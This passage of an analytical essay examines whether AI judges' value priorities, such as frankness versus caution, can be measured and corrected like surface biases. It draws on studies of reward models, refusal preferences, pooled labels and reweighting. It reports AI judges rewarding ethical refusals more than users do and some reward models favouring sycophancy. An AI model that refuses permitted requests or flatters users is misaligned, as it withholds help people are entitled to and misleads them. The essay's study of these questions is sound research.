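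Researchers clearly build on earlier work. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) traces how the MT-Bench paper's short list of biases, which included position and length bias, led to broader catalogues, one of which measures twelve types. Soumik released the 375 controlled pairs and the code for others to use, but warned that a correction tuned to one company's models may not work on another's.

Some newer tools find biases and then help remove them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six features that one reward model seemed to overvalue, using 50 pairs of answers the model had scored. Further training aimed at such features improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. Lai and colleagues also used their discoveries in training. One judge, built on Mistral 7B, erred on 14.3% of a general benchmark before extra training, 20.6% after training on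 ordinary preference data, and 13.3% when that data included answers rewritten to exploit the discovered biases.

There is also evidence that such tools can find more than surface biases. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. When applied to RewardBench 2, a collection of preference data, the tool identified length and formatting, as well as apologetic refusals, without being told to look for them. The paper found these patterns in the benchmark's labels but did not test them on a reward model.

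*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) offers the best case for the optimist, because its method found excessive caution in AI judges without anyone having to suspect it first. The researchers removed questions with an objectively correct answer, the only kind Lai and colleagues used to confirm a bias, which left 27,734 pairs of answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data into a few recurring features, to look for ways in which the two answers in a pair tended to differ. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one affected the verdicts of three AI judges and of human annotators. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both about six percentage points less favourable than the humans to answers that fulfilled harmful or inappropriate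 requests instead of refusing. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 preferred answers about facts and formal procedures to ones that suggested lawsuits or surveillance, about 16 points more strongly than Reddit users did.

An older result suggests why a new kind of search can be more useful than repeating the old one. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analysed an experiment in which students looked for 16 planted faults in two railway-signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. A student reading code missed 42.6% of the faults on average. If two readers' mistakes were independent, both would miss the same fault 18.1% of the time, but the estimate from the data is 24.4%, because a fault that one reader misses is probably hard to see by reading. For one reader and one tester,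 the estimate is only 18.9%, even though testers alone did slightly worse than readers alone. Similarly, more tests against answer keys would probably keep missing the priorities that earlier tests missed, whereas a method like that of Wedgwood and colleagues has different blind spots.

This reply is strong on detection, but even there the tools can't yet describe much of what drives the judge's choices. The readable features that Wedgwood and colleagues found predicted GPT-5.1's verdicts with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods whose features mostly had no reliable description in words scored 0.81.

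The reply is much weaker on what the target should be. A gap of 16 points between GPT-5.1 and Reddit users doesn't show which of them gives better legal advice, and Wedgwood and colleagues leave to future work the question of which preferences a judge ought to have. *RewardExplainer* lists a preference for quantified uncertainty among its potential faults, but a patient who asks how long he has to live may want exactly that. Correction can also have uneven effects. Although the Mistral judge improved overall, its error rate in the benchmark's safety category rose from 13.6% before any extra training to 20.2% after training on the rewritten answers. The error rate of a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B also rose in that category, but by less.

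### The extrapolator's circle

The tools might carry over, but it is hard to see how anyone could know before trying them. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the general form of this problem the extrapolator's circle. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, explains it with the case of aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause cancer in rats but, as far as tests showed, not in mice. Scientists wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. They extrapolate from animals because they can't run the experiment on people, but to justify the extrapolation they need to know that people respond in the same way, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the animals. Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the process where a difference is likely and would matter. Mice were extremely good at neutralizing the poison at a late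 stage of metabolism, while rats and humans were not, so the rat was the better guide.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this remedy helps less when nobody has yet tried the intervention in the new setting. Free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region and fail in another where people use them for fishing, and statistics from a place that has never had the nets can't show which will happen there. Khosrowi suggests gathering other kinds of evidence, for example by asking people what they would do with a net.

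Developers have one advantage over toxicologists: they can try to change a value priority in a copy of an evaluator and see what happens, so they hardly need to extrapolate for that step. But such a test can't show whether people with different values will agree on a target, or whether a company will maintain the change through several generations of models. On those questions, the record of surface biases may be the best guide available for some time, so it matters how similar correcting those biases is to revising value priorities.

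Following Steel, we should compare surface biases and value priorities at the stages where they could most easily differ. It isn't enough that both occur in the same models and respond to the same training methods. A test must be able to make an answer more cautious without making it less accurate or useful, much as swapping two answers changes only their order. People who disagree about a priority need a standard they would all accept for checking the judge, as they accept that order shouldn't matter. The correction has to change the priority itself, because there is no equivalent of reversing the order that would cancel out a preference for caution.

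Whoever runs the evaluator also has to want the correction, and still want it when the next model arrives. Public leaderboards gave developers a reason to correct length bias, but a company may have no comparable reason to give up an overcautious judge, especially if its lawyers prefer the cautious results.

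## The difference between an error and a priority

A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first makes an error, because nearly everyone agrees that the order of the answers should not affect the verdict. The developer therefore knows before running the test that swapping the answers should leave the verdict unchanged. A priority matters when two things worth having conflict. A cautious answer and a frank answer to a cancer patient each offer something the other lacks, so the patient loses something of value whichever one the judge picks.

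Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, use the words differently. They call sensitivity to irrelevant features "bias" and reserve "error" for failures of knowledge or reasoning, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. Those failures can be checked against an answer key, so they raise no question about values.

### Two judges that pass every test

Suppose the two cancer answers are equal in accuracy and length, answer A is one unit franker, and answer B is one unit more cautious. In the toy score, the gap between them is then

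$$r_A - r_B = w_f \times 1 - w_c \times 1$$

A judge that gives frankness a weight of 0.6 and caution a weight of 0.4 scores A 0.2 higher than B and picks A, while a judge with the weights reversed scores B 0.2 higher and picks B.

Both judges pass the swap test with a flip rate of zero, since neither score has a term for position. They also pass the padding test, because repeated sentences add neither frankness nor caution and the weight on length is zero. Yet they rank the answers to a dying man differently. Any other weights on frankness and caution would also have passed, because the tests only require the weights on position and length to be zero.

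The disagreement can also be hard to notice. If answer A is franker by f units and answer B is more cautious by c units, the first judge picks A whenever f/c is above 2/3, while the second picks A only when f/c is above 3/2. The judges differ only when f/c is between those two values, so they would agree almost every time on a benchmark of pairs where one answer is much franker and only slightly less cautious.

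### Varying caution alone

Perturbation tests can also reveal these weights. A developer could write otherwise identical versions of answer B, each a little more cautious than the last, and find the point at which the judge changes its verdict. The first judge would switch to B once B was more than 1.5 units more cautious than A, and the second once the difference exceeded two thirds of a unit. These thresholds are the judges' exchange rates between frankness and caution, and researchers have fitted similar weights to real judges.

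The objection is correct about detection, but it doesn't establish how large the effect should be. In the swap test, any effect is a fault because the right effect is zero. More caution should have some effect, because caution is worth something. A developer who measures an exchange rate of 1.5 has nothing to compare it with. Someone who thinks the rate should be 1 will find it too high, and someone who thinks it should be 2 will find it too low.

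In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply a related distinction from social science to AI judges. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They argue that research on AI judges has concentrated on reliability. Validity requires a precise definition of the thing measured, and "a good answer to a dying patient" has no precise definition until somebody decides how much weight to give frankness relative to caution. A developer can then test whether a judge is valid, but people who disagree about the weights will disagree about the definition.

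Reliability is easier to check, even when judges deal with social bias. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 3,822 AI-written replies to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two workers lacked stamina. The judges had to decide whether each reply pointed to one person, the other or neither. A realistic mixture of typos, slang and missing punctuation changed 12.3% of the verdicts of Llama 3.1 8B and 1.8% of those of Gemma 4 12B. Across the four judges, verdicts changed from neutral to biased far more often than the reverse. These changes are errors, because a typo doesn't alter whom a reply points to.

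### Gender and race

Some faults that involve values are errors too. Nearly everyone agrees that an answer shouldn't lose marks because its author is a woman or is black, so a developer can vary those features much as they would vary the order of the answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues did this in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 types of bias.

They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For gender and race, they put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer and left the worse one alone. For length, formatting and tone, a language model rewrote the pair so that the worse answer had the tempting feature. They then counted how many of an evaluator's correct verdicts became wrong. These are the results for five of the 18 evaluators:

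| Evaluator | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Position | Gender | Race | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 10.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini (judge) | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% | 18.9% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (judge) | 36.2% | 42.2% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 22.0% | 28.8% | 26.9% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | – | 15.2% | 21.1% | 11.4% |
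| Tulu 3 8B (reward model) | 30.8% | 40.4% | 18.6% | – | 33.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Reward models score one answer at a time, so position bias doesn't apply to them. The last column also includes types of bias not shown, such as a preference for answers that cite authorities.

These rates probably overstate the bias of the better judges, because they count only verdicts that changed from right to wrong. Across all types, 384 of Claude's verdicts changed that way, but 291 changed from wrong to right, a net loss of only about two points of accuracy. The identity test also compares an answer that has the extra sentence with one that has none, so a judge may be penalizing an irrelevant remark. Comparing "I am a woman" with "I am a man" would avoid this problem. But irrelevance can't easily explain why the Tulu model reversed 55.0% of its correct verdicts on race and 33.5% on gender, since both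 sentences are equally irrelevant.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues then trained evaluators on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the tempting features. For a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, the overall rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after similar training without the special pairs. For two reward models, the rates were 12.2% and 9.3% with the new method, compared with 33.3% and 31.2% after standard training. The loss in general accuracy was small. The first of these reward models scored 0.7 points higher on one general benchmark and 2.6 points lower on another.

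The results after training combine all types of bias, so they don't show whether racial bias fell as much as length bias. But the researchers could use one method for both, because in each case they knew which answer should win.

### The same answer in 23 languages

Language is another feature that a developer can change while keeping the content. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The AI judges' average scores differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored high, while Italian, French and Spanish scored low. The reward models showed a similar pattern, and English scored lowest.

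The usual check is whether an evaluator picks the better of two answers in the same language, and it doesn't detect this. Evaluators could pick the better answer more than 90% of the time and still treat languages very differently when a developer applied one cut-off score to all of them. The share of answers above the cut-off differed between languages by as much as 43 percentage points. In one pair, the worse answer accepted the premise of the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" A reward model scored it −4.51 in English, too low to pass, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, high enough to pass.

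A safety filter that is more lenient in Hindi than in English has a morally serious fault, but it is still clear that the filter should be equally strict in both languages. Adjusting the scores by a fixed amount for each language closed 60.9% of the gap on average. The rest is harder to remove, partly because the size of the bias varies from one answer to the next.

Even this invariance has limits, because customs differ on how directly a doctor should speak to a dying patient. A faithful translation of answer A may seem ordinary in one country and brutal in another. People who want a harmful text to get the same score in every language may not want that for a prognosis.

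Judging whether a single sentence is hate speech can raise questions of both error and priority. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared AI moderation systems on statements about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they classified as hate speech. One test sentence said that all members of a group, named by a slur, are great people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation system treated slurs as harmful whatever the context, while other systems gave more weight to the friendly sentiment. Most people would call it an error if a system's verdict depended on which group the slur referred to, but whether the slur or the praise should count for more is a question of priority.

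### Political pairs

It seems that political bias could be treated the same way as race. In November 2025, Anthropic described an automated version of its "Paired Prompts" test, which gives a chatbot requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and compares the replies. In a sample pair from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one request is for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other is for an argument that the Act weakens it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published a month earlier, instead scores replies to representative user prompts on several measurable kinds of bias.

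Both tests examine chatbots, but a developer could use similar pairs to check whether an AI judge gives equal scores to equally good replies from each side. In the race test, only one sentence of the text changes, but the two healthcare replies have to differ throughout, so somebody must judge whether they are equally helpful, which is difficult.

Anthropic ran into this when it checked its own AI graders. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the company also had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts, and that the results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also conceded, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

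Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. A chatbot that argued equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they don't would treat both sides equally but badly misrepresent the evidence. So an invariance is easy to defend when two texts are identical except for the party label. It gets harder to defend as the texts diverge, until the tester is weighing one value against another.

### Refusals

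A chatbot that refuses a request may prevent harm, but it also withholds help. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) compared how people and AI judges weigh the two, using 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena. A classifier from Pasch's earlier *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) separated ethical refusals, such as "I can't help with that because it may be harmful", from technical ones, such as those that cite a lack of current data. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs of answers that users had voted on.

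| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: share that won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals: estimated effect on chance of winning | −32 points | −12 points | −23 points |
| Technical refusals: share that won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusals: estimated effect on chance of winning | −20 points | −20 points | −29 points |

The raw shares exaggerate the difference because users declared far more ties than the judges did. The regression estimates are better evidence because they account for the length of the answer and for whether the opposing answer was also a refusal. By these estimates, GPT-4o penalized technical refusals about as much as users did, but penalized refusals on ethical grounds much less. Newer judges may share this leniency toward ethical refusals, since Wedgwood and colleagues found a gap in the same direction between GPT-5.1 and human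 annotators on harmful requests.

Pasch calls the difference a "moderation bias" but declines to say whether the users or the judges are right, which seems correct given these data. The users who voted had typed the requests themselves, and someone who has just been refused is hardly impartial about it. Their votes also don't represent third parties whom an answer might harm, or children who use the same chatbot. But the judges' developers trained them to value safety, and that training may have gone too far. Some refusals are plainly mistaken, like refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. For borderline requests, swapping the order of the answers or padding one of them can't show whether 8% or 31% is closer to the right figure.

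### When length is a merit

In the same regression, an answer one standard deviation longer than average was 10.8 points more likely to win with users, 5.8 points with GPT-4o and 13.5 points with Llama 3 70B. The record counts length among the corrected biases, but GPT-4o's length effect is too large only if the right effect is zero, and it is too small if the users are right.

Neither standard is obviously correct, since users may be too easily impressed by long answers. The padding test can show that a judge rewards repetition, but not how much detail a good answer should have.

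Formatting is no simpler. While preparing their training data, Zhou, Huang and colleagues had a language model add headings and structure to a poor reply to the message "I want to argue with you". The new version was a guide to productive debate. The model that checked the pairs judged it better than the reply people had originally preferred, which agreed to argue and asked for a topic. The researchers discarded the pair because the change had affected more than the reply's appearance. A person who wanted an argument might well have disagreed with the checker.

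### Labels as the standard

Since priorities have no invariance to test against, a developer may fall back on human labels. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a sophisticated method of this kind. CallM adjusts a judge's confidence so that it matches human preferences within many groups of comparisons at once, including groups that nobody has named in advance. For a group g, the paper defines the judge's bias as

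$$\text{bias}_g(f) = \max_{I} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f(X) \mid g(X) = 1,\ f(X) \in I\,\big] \Big|$$

Here X is the question with its two answers, f(X) is the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, and Y is 1 if the human labeller preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. Each I is a range of confidence values, such as 0.7 to 0.8. The formula averages the gap between the labels and the judge's confidence within each range, then takes the largest of these averages.

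Suppose a judge is 80% confident in the cautious answer across a group of questions about prognosis, and labellers choose that answer 70% of the time. The bias is 10 percentage points, and the correction lowers the judge's confidence to 70%. If a second set of labellers, perhaps hospice nurses, chose the cautious answer only 30% of the time, the same method would lower the judge's confidence to 30%. Both corrected judges would be unbiased by the definition, but they would give opposite advice.

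The paper explicitly distinguishes this notion of bias from consistency when the answers swap places. If labellers tended to favour the first answer they read, a judge that did so to the same degree would have no position bias under the formula but would fail the swap test.

None of this is a defect if the aim is to predict what labellers will prefer, as it is in the paper. On five benchmarks, CallM reduced the measured bias and improved the judge's predictions. But a judge that predicts labellers perfectly has their priorities, and someone still has to choose the labellers and tell them what to look for. Chehbouni and colleagues found that researchers don't always give AI judges and human raters the same instructions, even simple ones. Of three papers that tested AI judges against human ratings of summaries' fluency, only one gave the judge the definition of fluency that the raters had used.

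### How pooled preferences decide

A developer might hope to avoid this choice by collecting labels from many kinds of people and training a reward model on all of them. The model usually doesn't receive any information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that rewards a candidate for each rival that a voter places below it:

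$$r(a) > r(b) \iff BC(a) > BC(b), \qquad BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

The set 𝒜 contains the candidate answers, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people prefer a to b. The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score.

Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose ten annotators compare three answers to the cancer patient: a frank one, a cautious one and an evasive one that changes the subject. Six rank them, from best to worst, frank, cautious, evasive. The other four dislike frankness so much that they rank them cautious, evasive, frank.

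| Answer | Preferred to frank | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to evasive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the cautious answer the highest score, although six of the ten annotators prefer the frank one. If the developer leaves the evasive answer, which nobody ranked first, out of the data, the frank answer scores highest. The model's priority between frankness and caution therefore depends on whether the data include that third answer.

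Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives college application advice to students, most of whom come from well-off families. The majority would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The poorer students lose far more than the others gain. More comparisons wouldn't necessarily help. The researchers also proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with three options in which the one with the highest total benefit comes second.

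Pooling does work well when annotators differ only through random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Averaging then removes the effects of carelessness, and the reward model generally ranks the answers by average benefit, as it should. When annotators differ because they have different values, the same calculation favors some of those values over others.

Another voting rule would not be neutral either. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views prevail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states more generally that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for collective decisions. Developers therefore choose such a rule even if they have never thought about voting.

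### Premises 1 and 2

Premise 1, that the corrected biases had measurable features and an agreed right answer, holds fully for position bias. For length bias, people agreed only on narrower principles and never on how long a good answer should be. The corrections succeeded partly because they didn't require agreement on the right length.

Premise 2, that value priorities often lack an agreed right answer, also holds. People agree much less about the prognosis, the borderline refusal or the slur in a friendly sentence than about the chest-pain case, where nearly everyone would put urgency before reassurance. The chest-pain case shows that the premise isn't true by definition.

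The premise doesn't hold for every fault that involves values. An optimist can fairly point out that bias by gender, race or language is a moral fault with a clear target, and that developers can attack it with the methods that worked on length. But whether people agree on the target depends on the case, and a developer who can require that a judge's verdicts not change with race doesn't have a similar requirement for caution.

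## Measuring and changing priorities without retraining

The best evidence against premise 3, that value priorities are harder to change than surface biases, comes from two September 2026 studies. Researchers measured dozens of an evaluator's priorities at once, then changed them without retraining it. Written instructions, the easiest way to change a judge, have worked much less well.

### Perception and prioritization

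Two judges can disagree about the cancer answers because only one recognizes that answer A is franker, or because both recognize it but give frankness different weights. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls comparing answers on each quality "perception" and weighing those qualities "prioritization".

To separate the two, they gathered 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked 21 judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, which answer in each pair was better. Each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, empathy and hedging, one attribute at a time and in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. The researchers counted an attribute comparison only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

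They then looked for the weights that best predict a judge's overall verdicts from its own attribute comparisons:

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ picks A}) \approx \sigma\big(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j^{\mathsf{T}}\,\mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

Here d_j is a list of 87 numbers, one for each attribute. Each number is +1 if judge j consistently finds more of the attribute in answer A, −1 if it consistently finds more in answer B, and 0 otherwise. The list w_j contains the judge's 87 weights. The product of the two lists is the sum of each number times its weight. The term b_j is a constant, and σ is the logistic function.

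Suppose the cancer answers differ on only two attributes, with answer A more direct and answer B more cautious. Suppose also that a judge's weights are 0.9 for directness and 0.5 for caution (invented figures), and that the constant is zero. The sum is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the predicted chance that the judge picks A is σ(0.4), or about 60%. If the weights are swapped, the chance is about 40%. The formula describes how a judge behaves, not necessarily what the model computes internally.

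The judges' perceptions were fairly similar. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had made consistently when they picked the same winner, and on 85.9% when they picked different winners. These averages leave out two small models that tended to choose the second answer whatever it contained; including them lowers the second figure to 83.6%. For one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred A and 11 preferred B, but all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found A more insightful.

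Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus", which slightly overstates the agreement. When two judges picked different winners, both gave consistent judgments on only 22% of the attribute comparisons. Without the consistency check, agreement was 69.5%. Agreement was also lower on some attributes that strongly affect the verdict, such as factual accuracy, where it was 64.2% across all 21 judges.

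But the judges agreed well on several attributes that bear on value priorities. Even when they picked different winners, they agreed 95.9% of the time on which answer moralized more, 90.6% on which leaned more towards refusal, and 83.8% on which framed things more cautiously. AI judges therefore seem able to tell which answer is more cautious in many ordinary pairs.

The weights differed much more between judges. Each judge's own weights were stable. When the researchers fitted them separately on two halves of the data, the estimated reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 is perfect. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. It was 0.575 when the researchers fitted every judge's weights using the same set of attribute comparisons, so differences in perception can't explain the disagreement. The weight on harmfulness varied between judges about five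 times as much as estimation error alone would produce.

On the shared comparisons, Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above a correct final answer, while the newer Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness. A developer who upgraded from one to the other would change the judge's priorities without deciding to.

### Overriding the judge's weights

Cao and colleagues next tried to change the priorities. They kept each judge's attribute comparisons, set aside its overall verdicts, and fitted 87 new weights to three quarters of the reference labels in each dataset. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

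Swapping the order of two answers cancels position bias without changing the judge, and reweighting comes close to doing the same for a preference for caution. The judge compares the answers on each attribute, and the developer's weights determine which answer wins. Comparing them on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls per pair. Cao and colleagues also tested four judges with only the six most important attributes, which takes 12 calls per pair and kept 70–87% of the full improvement.

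Reweighting also needs few labels. The researchers compared it with fine-tuning, which retrains the model itself, on the same four judges. The figures are agreement with the reference labels:

| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | Reweighted, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
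| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges, and fine-tuning made two of them worse. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. The results with few labels matter more for value priorities, because the people whose views a developer would want are often busy. At three minutes per pair, a hospice nurse could label 256 pairs in about 13 hours.

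The average improvement depends heavily on one dataset, RM-Bench. In every pair that Cao and colleagues took from it, the better answer was plain and the worse one was more elaborate and formatted. Weights that penalize length and formatting can nearly solve such a test, and average agreement on RM-Bench rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. This is a real success, but again one against surface bias. Across the other 16 datasets, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

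Some judgements also got worse. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer, average agreement fell by 2.35 points, and agreement for Kimi K3, the largest judge, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A strong judge can sometimes work out which answer is right, and 87 coarse comparisons probably lose much of that reasoning. A developer could avoid the damage by reweighting only on questions without a correct answer, but would have to sort the questions first.

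### Where the target comes from

Most of the 87 attributes concern quality, such as clarity or depth. Cao and colleagues class only six under alignment: harmfulness, moralizing, neutrality, refusal, safety conservatism and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Caution in framing is a separate attribute. They measured success by overall agreement with the labels and did not try to change one value priority without affecting the others. Their method also gives each attribute a single weight per dataset, so it can't make a judge favour frankness for patients who ask for numbers and gentleness for those who don't. They suggest weights that depend on the question as a next step.

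Someone also has to supply the labels, and the datasets in the study differ in whether their labels favour verbose answers. Choosing the more verbose answer matched the labels 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, but only 27% of the time in the benchmark PPE Best-of-K. Reweighting a judge would probably make it favour longer answers if the developer used Nectar and shorter ones if they used PPE Best-of-K. Since Nectar's labels came from an AI system, a developer who used them would also be copying another evaluator's priorities.

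### A reward model with labelled weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model with the labelled weights that ordinary ones lack. They started from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long public document about how its models should behave, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 items. Each item describes one behaviour, such as overstating certainty, and has its own scoring scale. Feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft are separate items, so a higher score always means more of the behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum:

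$$r(x, y) = \sum_k \beta_k\, s_k(x, y)$$

Here s_k is the score an AI grader gives response y on item k, and β_k is the weight on that item. The experiments used 89 of the items, mostly ones where the responses varied enough to be informative.

To get starting weights, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B rank candidate responses with the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A conventional reward model would have hidden Gemma's preference for sycophancy in a single score.

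The grader measured sycophancy with a perturbation test, because a response that agrees with a user may simply be right. It compared each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance had changed.

Gaebler and colleagues then penalized sycophancy and left the other weights as they were. For each prompt, they picked the candidate response with the highest reward, and they fine-tuned a chatbot on these responses. They then asked the chatbot to rate a text on a five-point scale, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. In all three models, the gap between the two ratings tended to be smaller when the penalty was stronger. This also held for written arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the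 grader's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

The same study also changed priorities that people disagree about, unlike sycophancy, which few would defend. When the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, the chatbots' answers became more conservative, even on political topics left out of training. When they raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the chatbots became more helpful and more harmful on requests where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. A developer could choose almost any balance within a wide range, and the two adjustments were largely independent. The main exception was that extra weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when the researchers had strongly favoured conservative arguments.

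This is better evidence against premise 3 than Cao and colleagues' results, because the researchers changed the weights of specific value priorities without retraining the evaluator and saw the intended effect in trained chatbots.

This approach, however, requires a grader to score every response on dozens of items, and a behaviour missing from the list has no weight to adjust. Gaebler and colleagues also selected responses from a fixed pool. In full reinforcement learning, the policy model keeps producing new responses and may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. They leave open how well their rewards would work in that setting.

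The choice of items also limits which priorities a reward model can learn. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Chatbots trained with conventional reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the itemized reward changed little. The list had an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that recorded which gender benefited. That omission was useful here, but if a developer's list had no item for frankness, the reward model would have trouble learning from nurses who valued it.

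### New definitions, old verdicts

Most developers who want to change a judge's priorities will edit its prompt, because this takes minutes and needs no labels. To compare this approach with reweighting, Cao and colleagues named the same six attributes in the instructions of four judges. Agreement with the reference labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points. But a list of attributes doesn't specify how to trade them off, and for Qwen3.5-4B, the judge with the largest gain, the fitted weights moved slightly further from the target weights.

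A stricter test is to give a judge a policy that conflicts with its training. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 judges, three of them made specifically for safety. The judges classified 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean as safe or unsafe. Human annotators had already recorded each request's topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any definition of safe. A written policy can serve as a reference standard even if other people would have written a different one.

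The standard definition covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. For most of these topics, it allowed neutral information. One altered definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of the five topics unsafe, so that even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" should fail. The researchers measured how far a judge responded by its flip rate:

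$$\text{Steer}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big\{ f_j(x_i \mid s') \neq f_j(x_i \mid s) \big\}$$

Here f_j(x_i | s) is judge j's verdict on request x_i under the standard definition s, and s′ is the altered definition. The bold 1 equals 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. Every flip in the swap test is a fault, but the developer wants some of the flips in this test. The altered definitions should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

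To test whether the judges had misunderstood the definitions, Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort the same requests into categories 1 and 2 by equivalent criteria, without mentioning safety. Changing the definition then changed more than twice as many verdicts as it had when the categories were called "safe" and "unsafe". If the judges had simply been unable to understand the criteria or the requests, renaming the categories should have made little difference. This suggests that they could understand a definition well enough to apply it to "1" and "2" but still not apply it to "safe" and "unsafe".

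The researchers split a verdict into two stages, f(x | s) = g(h(x), s). The function h works out what a request is about and how severe it is, and g turns that into a verdict under the definition s. They trace the resistance to g and explain it with Bayes' rule. Suppose a judge's training makes the odds 99 to 1 that a request for self-harm resources is safe, and the strict definition counts as evidence of 20 to 1 that it is unsafe (both figures are invented). The probability of "unsafe" is then 20/119, or about 17%, so the judge still answers "safe". Training has not set such odds for the label "1". If its odds start out even, the same evidence raises its probability to 20/21, or about 95%.

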